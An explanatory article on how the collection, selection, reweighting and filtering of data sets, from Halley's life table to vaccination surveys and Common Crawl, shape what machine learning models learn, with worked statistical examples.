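# How the collection and structuring of large data sets shape what machine learning systems learn

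## What is training data, and what does a model take from it?

Training data is the collection of examples from which a machine learning system learns its behaviour. The system, or model, is a computer program with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets those numbers so that the program's outputs fit the examples. The examples may be photographs with the names of the objects in them, hospital records, or trillions of words from the web. In every case, somebody made the examples, kept them and converted them into a form a computer can process. The examples also cover only part of the model's target population, which is the full set of cases on which people will later use it. How the examples came about therefore affects what the model learns.

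People made predictions from records long before computers. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with Caspar Neumann, a pastor who tallied births and deaths in Breslau, now Wrocław, in the late seventeenth century. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley turned the tallies into a life table. Of about 34,000 inhabitants, roughly 1,000 were under one year old, 855 were between one and two, and so on. From this Halley could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so a fair price for a life annuity. The English crown was then undercharging young buyers for annuities and overcharging old ones. Halley's method required no theory of disease, but it assumed that the future would resemble the past and that English buyers would die at about the same rate as the people of Breslau.

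### Fitting a model to examples

Suppose a training set holds $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct output $y_i$. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output when its parameters have the values $\theta$, and let a loss function $\ell$ measure how bad an output is. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

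In practice, the computer starts from random parameters, calculates the loss on a small batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. The formula includes only the $n$ examples, so it weights each case by the number of times it occurs in the data and leaves out any case that nobody recorded.

When a model outputs a probability, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. For example, given an invented data set of 200 restaurant reviews, a model might have to use the subject of each review to predict whether the review is a complaint.

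| Subject of review | Complaints | Praise | Share of complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The waiter | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| The dessert | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |

For reviews about the waiter, a model that assigns probability $q$ to a complaint has an average loss of $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $q = 0.9$. It reaches its minimum, 0.61, at $q = 0.7$, the frequency in the table. The same is true for the other row and for any table of this kind, so a model minimizes its loss by reproducing the conditional frequencies of its data.

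Now suppose that only one diner in ten is unhappy with the waiter, but unhappy diners write far more reviews than happy ones. The minimum is still at 0.7. The model's estimate is accurate for reviews but not for dinners, and no one could detect the difference from the 200 reviews alone.

A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible inputs, so similar inputs must share parameters instead of each having its own entry in a table. This sharing also allows the model to give sensible answers to inputs that were not in its training data. It smooths the frequencies the model learns, but they still come from the records.

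### Labels, tokens and big data

In labelled data, each input comes with an answer that training treats as correct, such as the digit that a handwritten mark stands for. People often have to supply these answers by hand, which is slow and expensive. Language models avoid most of that work because the answers are already in the text. Software cuts the text into tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In effect, the model is fitting the review table with an enormous number of rows, one for every possible beginning of a text. For the beginning "The capital of Australia is", the best prediction is the mixture of Canberra and Sydney that follows those words in the training text.

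Developers train language models in phases. The long first phase, pretraining, uses broad data, largely from web archives such as Common Crawl. The later phases, called post-training, adapt the model's behaviour with smaller, more specific data sets, such as sample conversations or human ratings of answers. One full pass over a data set is called an epoch.

Text, images and audio are unstructured data, meaning they have no predefined fields. A hospital database with columns for blood pressure and date of birth is structured, because someone decided in advance what to record about each patient. With unstructured data, people make much of that decision later, when they convert the material into training examples.

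The term "big data" dates from the 1990s and is usually defined by volume (how much data there is), variety (how many types and sources it mixes) and velocity (how fast it arrives). Greater volume makes the estimated frequencies more precise. Variety means that different parts of a data set were produced in different ways, while the average in the training formula weights each part by its size. Velocity matters because records go out of date as new ones arrive. Because a data set can have all three and still represent the wrong people, some definitions add veracity, the reliability of the data.

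### What the i.i.d. assumption guarantees

Low loss on recorded examples is useful only if it carries over to new cases. The standard argument that it does assumes that training examples and future cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Developers keep a random part of the data out of training and measure the loss on it. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) states that if the assumption holds, this held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new cases, meaning that on average it is neither too high nor too low.

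Statistics also supplies the margin of error. For an error rate $\nu$ on $n$ independent test examples, Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, use the classic interval

$$\nu \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\nu(1-\nu)}{n}}$$

where $z$ is about 2 for 95% confidence. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 examples is thus 1% ± 0.2%. The interval holds for a single use of the test set, and it covers only the luck of the draw. If the new cases come from a different distribution, the true error can lie far outside it.

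Any such difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift. The joint distribution of inputs and outputs factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the relation of output to input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. A cartoon dog is still a dog, but the program may misclassify it because cartoons contributed nothing to the average loss, so training never adjusted the parameters for them.

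Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to detect pneumonia in summer chest X-rays and then used in winter, when more patients have the disease. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If 5% of summer patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 30% chance of having the disease. If 20% of winter patients have it, that chance rises to about 67%. The summer model's probabilities are therefore much too low in winter, even though the disease looks the same on an X-ray. A hospital that knows the winter rate can correct them by rescaling the odds, without collecting new X-rays.

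Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$ itself. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) mentions film recommendation, where Westerns lost their appeal over the years. The film is the same, but the correct prediction of whether a viewer will like it has changed. Old examples now pull the model towards a wrong answer, so correcting it requires new examples.

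### Census workers and high-school students

A 1992 competition in machine handwriting recognition gave an early measurement of how much such a shift can reduce accuracy. The US Census Bureau had heard for decades that machines would soon read handwriting, and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help test the claim. According to Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992), in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, 26 organisations returned results. The training characters NIST supplied came from forms that Census field workers had filled in, while the test characters came from forms that 500 high-school students completed as a short class exercise.

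Many competitors had measured error rates below 1% on held-out digits from the training set, and then did much worse on the test, as LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, recall. The held-out figure was a fair estimate for census workers' digits. To separate the effect of the data from that of the competing programs, NIST afterwards ran one simple classifier on every combination of the two sources:

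| Source of training digits | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The error quadruples on the students' digits when a system is trained on census data. When it is trained on student data, the error is nearly the same on both tests, which suggests that the students' writing was varied enough to include most of what the census workers wrote. The census workers' writing did not cover the students' as well. For instance, the European seven with a bar through it was far more common among the students. Kodak entered two versions of its system that differed only in whether crossed sevens were added to the training data, and adding them lowered the error from 4.7% to 4.1%.

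Wilkinson and colleagues considered it unproven that census workers write more neatly than teenage students. Only 2,100 of 3,400 field workers had returned the form, and they were probably the more motivated ones. NIST also used an older version of its software to cut the census forms into single characters than it used for the students' forms. Out of a possible 65,000 digits on 500 forms, the older version isolated 53,449 and the newer one 58,646. The older version failed mostly on characters that touched or overlapped. If those characters are also hard to read, the software had removed difficult cases from the census training set and left them in the student test set. For letters, the two sources differed, but neither was clearly harder.

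LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories responded by reshuffling the data into Modified NIST, or MNIST, which became one of the most heavily used benchmarks in the field. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025), MNIST has 30,000 training images and 5,000 public test images from each group, with no writer in both sets. The training and test data follow the same distribution by construction, and the best published accuracy has reached 99.87%.

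That repair matched the training data to the test data, but it did not ensure that the test data matched any real use. The people who address envelopes are not an even blend of Census staff and high-school students. When Wagstaff assembled NIST digits into valid US ZIP codes, the mix of digits also changed, from mostly 1, 2, 7 and 9 in the MNIST test set to mostly 0, 3, 4 and 5. A network that misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits got 2.99% of the ZIP codes wrong. Some increase was inevitable, since all five digits have to be right. The error rate also varied by place, from about zero in Vermont to 8% in part of Los Angeles, and a single benchmark score doesn't show that variation.

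### How loss falls as data grows

For language models, researchers have measured how much additional data helps. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted the final loss with a formula that became the standard scaling law:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

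Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model of the data would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the added loss from too little data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and re-estimated the constants as $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$. With these values, each doubling of the data removes about 22% of the data term. Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, has a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, for a predicted loss of 2.00. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with the same computing budget, has 70 billion parameters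 and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075, for a predicted loss of 1.97. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) showed that the formula is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data, because extra data and extra parameters help more in combination than the simple sum allows. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power made the prediction errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller.

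Neither version distinguishes one token from another. $D$ is a count, so a token of advertising spam weighs as much as a token from a physics textbook. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the standard law also assumes every token is new to the model. Later experiments with filtered, remixed and repeated text test whether tokens are interchangeable. Even if they were, $E$ would still be the loss of a perfect model of the recorded text. For the reviews about the waiter, that loss is 0.61. More reviews of the same kind would bring a model closer to that loss and to a 70% share of complaints, but not to the actual share of diners who were unhappy, which was one in ten.

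## Why does a larger sample not cure a biased one?

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for errors like the one in the restaurant reviews. He started from an agency's question about whether a survey of 5% of a population is more trustworthy than administrative records that cover 80% of it. The answer depends on how strongly a person's chance of being in the records is correlated with the quantity of interest. Even a very weak correlation can cancel most of the advantage of size.

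### The error of a sample mean

In a population of $N$ people, let $G_j$ be the value of interest for person $j$, such as 1 for an unhappy diner and 0 for a happy one. Let $R_j$ be 1 if that person is in the data and 0 if not. If the data include $n$ people, the fraction recorded is $f = n/N$, which is also the average of $R$ over the population.

The sample mean is the sum of $R_jG_j$ divided by the sum of $R_j$. Dividing both sums by $N$ turns this into the population average of $RG$ over $f$. The error is the difference between that and the true mean:

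$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \frac{\overline{RG}}{f} - \bar{G}_N = \frac{\overline{RG} - f\,\bar{G}_N}{f} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. A covariance also equals the correlation $\rho$ of the two variables times their standard deviations. Since $R$ is only ever 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting this, and writing $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $G$, gives Meng's identity:

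$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the data, and negative if they are less likely. The second factor falls to zero as the data approach a full census, and the third is large when people's values vary widely. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for any data set whose recorded values are correct.

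Suppose the waiter served 1,000 diners, and 70 of the 100 unhappy ones and 30 of the 900 happy ones wrote reviews. Then 100 of the 1,000 diners wrote reviews, so $f$ is 0.1 and the second factor is 3. The standard deviation is 0.3 and the correlation is 2/3. The product of all three factors is 0.6, which equals the difference between the share of reviews that are complaints (70%) and the share of diners who were unhappy (10%).

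Under random sampling, $\rho$ is zero on average, and its typical size in any one sample is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is why pollsters can usually ignore the size of the population. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it. When people select themselves, $\rho$ need not shrink as the population grows. The error is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$ when measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, so the same weak correlation produces a larger error by this measure in a larger population.

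Researchers cannot calculate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has $R = 1$. They also need the true mean from an outside source, such as the election results that follow a poll.

### What 2.3 million answers are worth

The identity also gives an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would have the same expected squared error. A random sample of size $n_{\text{eff}}$ has a squared error of about $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's expression gives

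$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng applied this formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed very roughly that all the polls of the last weeks had together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He used a large online election survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With $f = 0.01$, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 400.

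A correlation of that size corresponds to very similar response rates, such as 0.95% among Trump supporters and 1.05% among everyone else. If the race were tied, 47.5% of the respondents would support Trump, an error of 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 has a standard error of the same size and a margin of error of 5 points. The usual formula applied to 2.3 million answers gives a margin of less than 0.07 points, so the interval around 47.5% would be far from the true 50%. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

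If pollsters doubled both response rates, to 1.9% and 2.1%, Trump's share of the answers would still be 47.5%. The effective sample would still be about 400, but their reported margin of error would shrink further. Meng's calculation also favors the polls, since it assumes that nobody lied, changed their mind or answered twice.

### A test on vaccination surveys

In 2021, three surveys estimated how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared those estimates with the count of doses kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

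| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it found respondents | Error in mid-May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

An error of 5% in the CDC's count would move each of these figures by about 3 points, too little to change the order. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the benchmark in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and had almost no chance of containing the benchmark. Because the true rate was known, Bradley and colleagues could solve the identity for $\rho$ and calculate each survey's effective size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. In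 April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective size of less than 10. By May, the Household Pulse's effective size was fewer than 750, a reduction of more than 99% from its actual size.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to an earlier version of this analysis. They had helped run the Facebook survey and agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect local outbreaks and follow trends. They therefore asked how large a random sample would have to be to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. The answer was more than 70,000 people early in the year, nearly 4,000 for 27 March (close to the survey's worst date), and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. A bias that is similar in every state largely cancels when states are compared.

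Estimates of trends are harder to defend. Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that the survey's error could grow during the vaccination campaign even if nobody's willingness to respond changed, because there were more vaccinated people to over-represent. This explains the growing error but does not remove it. Both large surveys correctly showed vaccination rising but, as Bradley and colleagues pointed out, exaggerated how fast.

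The reply also noted that the identity does not separate the effect of who answered from the effect of how they answered. Both large surveys asked whether the respondent had received a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether the respondent knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. That wording may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. If so, it explains some of the gap, and the calculated $\rho$ includes both effects. Nobody put both questions to the same people, so the size of the wording effect is unknown.

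The two analyses are compatible because effective sample size depends on the question as well as the data set. The same responses were equivalent to fewer than ten random ones for estimating the national rate, but to thousands for ranking the states.

### From averages to predictions

Training a predictive model amounts to estimating many averages at once, one for each kind of input. A bias in the overall average may or may not carry over to them. Write $s = 1$ for a case that enters the data. By Bayes' rule, the relation between input $x$ and output $y$ in the recorded cases is

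$$p(y \mid x, s=1) = p(y \mid x) \times \frac{p(s=1 \mid x, y)}{p(s=1 \mid x)}$$

If the chance of being recorded depends only on the input, a case of covariate shift, the fraction equals 1 and the recorded relation is the true one. If the restaurant's website loses nine in ten of its reviews about dessert, for example, the overall share of complaints rises from 45% of the original 200 reviews to about 65% of the remaining 110. But the share is still 0.70 for the waiter and 0.20 for dessert, so a model that predicts from the subject of the review learns the same two numbers as before, with fewer examples for dessert.

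More data can make up for uneven sampling only if every kind of input still occurs in the data and the model is flexible enough to fit the true relation everywhere. A straight line fitted to a curve will follow the stretch where most of the examples lie and miss the rest. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues proved a general version of this in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) for kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to very flexible curves. With enough data, the fitted model approaches the best approximation it can make for the training inputs. If the model can represent the true relation, that approximation is also the best one for any other inputs. Otherwise, the best approximations for the training inputs and for other inputs differ, and more data of the same kind will not remove the difference.

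Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, tested the effect on UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, then tested them on 9,000 others whose ages could differ from those in the training set. Training on younger people made predictions for older people worse. Gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, reduced this harm but did not remove it, and it outperformed a linear model both with and without the age shift.

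Selection on outcomes is different, because even the most flexible model cannot correct it. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that if recording depends on the outcome, and the input has no further effect on recording, the odds in the data are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two recording rates. Among the 1,000 diners, 70% of the unhappy ones and 3.3% of the happy ones wrote a review, a ratio of 21. The true odds of being unhappy are 1 to 9, so the odds in the reviews are 21 to 9, a probability of 70%, and a perfect model of the reviews would reproduce those odds.

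The correction is to rescale the odds as for the winter X-rays, here dividing them by 21. Medical researchers can do this when they have deliberately recruited as many patients with a rare disease as without it, because they know how common the disease is outside the study. The people running a restaurant website don't know how many satisfied diners stayed silent, so they can't make this correction. Hospital data have a related gap when doctors lose touch with patients and never learn their outcomes. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) notes that such patients often drop out of the study population.

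The outcome a language model predicts is the next token, so its training text is selected on outcomes whenever people are more likely to write down one true thing than another. For example, diners describe terrible service but don't bother to mention ordinary service.

Selection can also distort the relation without depending directly on the outcome. Dockès and colleagues give the example of estimating a tumour's size from a scan whose appearance also depends on the dose of a contrast agent. Suppose, in a simplified version, that brightness is the sum of tumour size and dose, each of which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A brightness of 3 then means either a small tumour with a high dose or a large tumour with a low one, so the average size is 1.5. If the hospital discards low-dose scans, every remaining scan with a brightness of 3 shows a small tumour, even though the hospital did not select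 patients by tumour size. The model learns a size of 1 for that brightness. If it is later used on scans with both doses, it underestimates the tumour in half of those with a brightness of 3. Recording the dose and giving it to the model would remove the ambiguity, but the model would still need some low-dose scans to learn from.

### Reweighting the sample

If researchers know how the sample differs from the population, they can count some examples more heavily than others. This method is called importance weighting. Each example receives the weight

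$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{training}}(x)}$$

and training minimises the weighted average of the losses. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the target population, provided that the relation of output to input is the same in both.

Suppose a population is half group A and half group B, but a sample of 1,000 contains 900 people from A and 100 from B. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, so each group counts as 500 people. If 20% of A and 60% of B would answer yes to a question, the raw sample shows 24% and the weighted sample shows the correct 40%.

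The correction costs precision, because half of the estimate now rests on 100 people. Bradley and colleagues use the standard formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_w = \frac{n}{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2}$$

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, the mean weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.9 × (5/9)² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so CV² is 1.78. The effective sample size of the 1,000 responses is therefore 1,000/(1 + 1.78), or about 360.

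Kish's effective sample size measures only the precision lost to uneven weights. It assumes that the weighting has removed the bias, whereas Meng's includes any bias that remains. For the Facebook survey, the reported weights imply a Kish size of roughly 170,000 a week, compared with Meng's figure of less than 10.

When a few examples have very large weights, the result can vary widely from one sample to the next. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes standard importance weighting as unstable in finite samples despite its theoretical appeal. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots of the weights in the example above increases the effective sample from 360 to 800, but group B then counts for only a quarter of the total instead of half. The choice of power involves a tradeoff between bias and precision, and the best choice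 depends on the data.

Reweighting may not be worthwhile for a flexible model. In the UK Biobank test, reweighting by age improved the linear model's predictions under the shift but worsened those of gradient boosting. The flexible model already fitted both young and old participants, so the weights only added noise. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe a similar result by Byrd and Lipton for neural networks, in which weighting affected early training but its effect faded once the network had separated the classes. Their own theorem shows that this depends on the model being able to represent the true relation.

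### Where reweighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample. If the sample contains nobody from group B, the formula divides by zero. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a data set for predicting heart failure that includes only men. Researchers can weight the men so that their ages match those of the general population, but the data still contain no information about how the disease appears in women. A flexible model has the same problem. It will still make predictions for women, but it must extrapolate them from the men because no training example constrains its output for women.

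A correction can also fail when every group is represented but the cause of selection is not recorded. Suppose half the people in every age group are vaccinated, and vaccinated people are twice as likely to answer a survey. Two-thirds of the respondents in each age group will then be vaccinated, and reweighting the age groups will not change that figure. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) states the general condition that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is observed must not depend on the outcome itself. This condition fails if an unrecorded factor influences both the outcome and whether it is observed.

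The vaccination surveys seem to have had a similar problem. The Facebook survey weighted its responses by age and gender but not by education. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of the population but only 21% of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated than graduates. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence played a part. Neither large survey recorded partisanship, and US Census agencies are not allowed to ask about it.

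Reweighting one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as Facebook's survey had done, raised its error by just one percentage point, to about 2 points. The Facebook survey's error was 11 points. The way Ipsos recruited its panel had made more difference than the weights. It had chosen addresses at random and given tablets and internet access to panellists who lacked them. Only 21 people in that wave were from this offline group, and leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point.

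Researchers who know some of the causes of selection can at least estimate how bad things might be. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, mention a model for predicting sepsis that hospitals across the United States adopted after its developers had trained it on data from three healthcare systems. Critics later found that it generalised poorly. A developer in that position might know the income and education of the whole population but have no individual records of, say, disability. The method of Liu and colleagues reweights the training cases by the known causes. It then multiplies the loss on each case by the largest factor by which the remaining causes could make such a case more common:

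$$R_{\text{target}} \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\big[\,w \cdot \phi \cdot \ell\,\big]$$

Here $w$ is the ordinary weight, $\phi$ is the worst-case factor and $\ell$ is the loss. In tests on synthetic data and two collections of medical records, the bound stayed close to the true loss. It requires training records that include the remaining causes, as well as the averages and spreads of those causes in the population. The bound still cannot account for a cause that nobody recorded anywhere, or for a group with no cases in the data.

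### When more data does help

Large data sets are still useful, and Meng's analysis often favours them for the kind of question the agency asked. He compared administrative records covering 80% of a population with a survey of 1% of it that had a 60% response rate. The records are the better source unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, the limit falls to 13. Size helps here because the records leave out few people, whereas the 2.3 million poll answers came from only 1% of voters.

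Variety often matters for prediction too. Dockès and colleagues criticise the habit in clinical research of selecting very similar patients, which makes statistical tests cleaner but produces models that fail on different patients. They recommend large, diverse data sets and flexible models. NIST's handwriting experiment supports this, since the classifier trained on the students' more varied digits had almost the same error on both groups.

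According to *From Garbage to Gold* (2026), highly flexible models have achieved state-of-the-art predictions from tables with many overlapping, error-prone columns and almost no manual cleaning. Its case study used automatically selected columns from a hospital's everyday records. Such tables may work partly because one column can supply information that is wrong in another. More columns also make it more likely that the inputs include a cause of selection, which a flexible model can then take into account. But the study concerns errors within records more than missing patients, and it does not separate the effect of diversity from that of volume.

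In the two-group example, which starts with 900 people from A and 100 from B, adding a million more people from A raises the effective sample size for the population average from 360 to just under 400, and no further number from A can raise it past 400. Adding only 100 more people from B raises it to about 655. The useful additions are the cases the data lack, and finding them requires an outside record of the population, such as a census, which developers don't have for text from the web.

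## How does the web become a training set, and what is left out?

Most open training sets for language models start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a small Californian non-profit has built since 2008. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The archive's main engineer told Baack that it covers a "very, very small" part of all web addresses, though people often describe it as a copy of the internet. Each crawl, roughly monthly, fetches two to three billion URLs from a database that held 25 billion in August 2023, and developers then discard most of the text.

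### How Common Crawl chooses pages

The crawler has to choose which domains to visit and how many pages to take from each. Since 2017 it has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a domain. For a domain $x$, the score is

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from domain $y$ to domain $x$. A direct link adds 1, a path of two links adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to $x$ adds nothing. Suppose three local websites link to a village choir's site, and nobody links to those three. The choir scores 3. With a single link from a directory to which 200 other domains link, it would score 1 + 200/2 = 101.

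Every page starts with its domain's score. The crawler raises the score of pages that are new or that it has not visited for a while. The cut-off for inclusion depends on the month's quota. Domains with high scores are more likely to be included and contribute more pages, but the crawl does not capture every page on them. For example, a crawl contains some Wikipedia articles but not all.

A page's chance of entering Common Crawl's data depends on who links to its site. Baack argues that this works against digitally marginalised communities. Common Crawl's director called the web "practically infinite" and had no good idea how comprehensive the data are.

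Common Crawl's archive contains few images or PDFs, and Facebook and other large social networks have long blocked its crawler. The crawler runs on servers in the United States, so multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because the crawler obeys sites' access rules and tries not to overload their servers.

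Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a billion tokens from a recent crawl with the million most visited websites. The two had a similar mix of languages and topics, except that the crawl had less adult content and more German. The similarity is reassuring about broad categories, but it is little evidence of whose pages are in each category.

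### A change in the crawler that looks like a change in the web

Thomas and colleagues tracked how the mix of topics changed from year to year in three training sets made from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. In all three, the sharpest change came in 2017. That year, the number of distinct hosts (roughly, websites) doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two.

Common Crawl widened its search during 2017. Its additions in January included all accessible pages within two links of the top million domains ranked by Alexa, a web-traffic company (*January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2017). It started the March crawl from the 8 million hosts with the highest harmonic centrality, and the April crawl from 16 million. By July it was using 50 million, as Sebastian (2017) announced on the project's mailing list. Only 18% of the July URLs had also been in the June crawl,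 whereas Common Crawl had reported a 56% overlap between March and April.

The evidence that the wider search caused the jump in topics is that the two happened at the same time. This evidence is fairly strong, because the three training sets were filtered differently and all changed most in the same year. Anyone using the archive to measure a topic's popularity could find a jump in 2017 even if people kept writing about the same things.

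Later crawls share a large stable part. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, analysed 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 on behalf of the Common Crawl Foundation, adapting a method that ecologists use to count animals. They treat the domains within the crawler's reach as balls in an urn. Each crawl draws a fraction $c$ of the balls. Between crawls a fraction $\alpha$ of the balls survives, and new ones replace the rest. The share of one crawl's domains that turn up again $t$ crawls later should then be

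$$g(t) = c\,\alpha^{t}$$

which falls towards zero. The same two numbers also predict how quickly the total count of distinct domains grows as crawls accumulate.

Paris and colleagues estimated $c$ and $\alpha$ from each of these curves separately and got different answers, so the domains cannot all behave alike. A model fits much better if it divides them into a core that every crawl includes and a remainder whose domains appear in only some crawls. Fitting this model to either curve gives a core of about 0.4 of the urn. The core's share of any single crawl is larger, because each crawl misses part of the remainder. If a crawl reached half of the remainder, for example, the core would supply 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%, of its domains.

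The urn contains only domains that are eligible under Common Crawl's rules, so 0.4 is not a share of the whole web. Still, a developer who combines many crawls will get the well-linked core repeatedly and the rest less often.

### Filtering the text

Developers convert the pages to plain text, which loses some content, and then filter them. Before March 2025, according to Common Crawl, its crawler also cut off files at 1 MiB, or about a million characters of code, so very long pages were already missing their ends.

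*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much web text survives filtering. It applied the filters behind two well-known training sets, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, to a random sample of about 670 million tokens. The sample came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens that contains the text of all crawls before 2023.

| Filter | What a document needs to pass | Tokens kept |
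| --- | --- | --- |
| English, alone | A high enough score from a language classifier | 28.2% |
| Repetition, alone | Few duplicate lines, paragraphs or word sequences | 45.3% |
| Common words, alone | At least two occurrences of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" or "with" | 50.4% |
| All RefinedWeb rules | The three rules above and several similar ones | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline | The RefinedWeb rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

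The filters must remove many of the same pages. A page in Turkish, for instance, will usually fail both the English test and the common-word test. If the first three filters acted independently, only 6.4% of the tokens would pass all of them, but 13% passed those three and several more. Of the tokens that pass the English filter, fewer than half pass the other rules and about 7% reach the final set.

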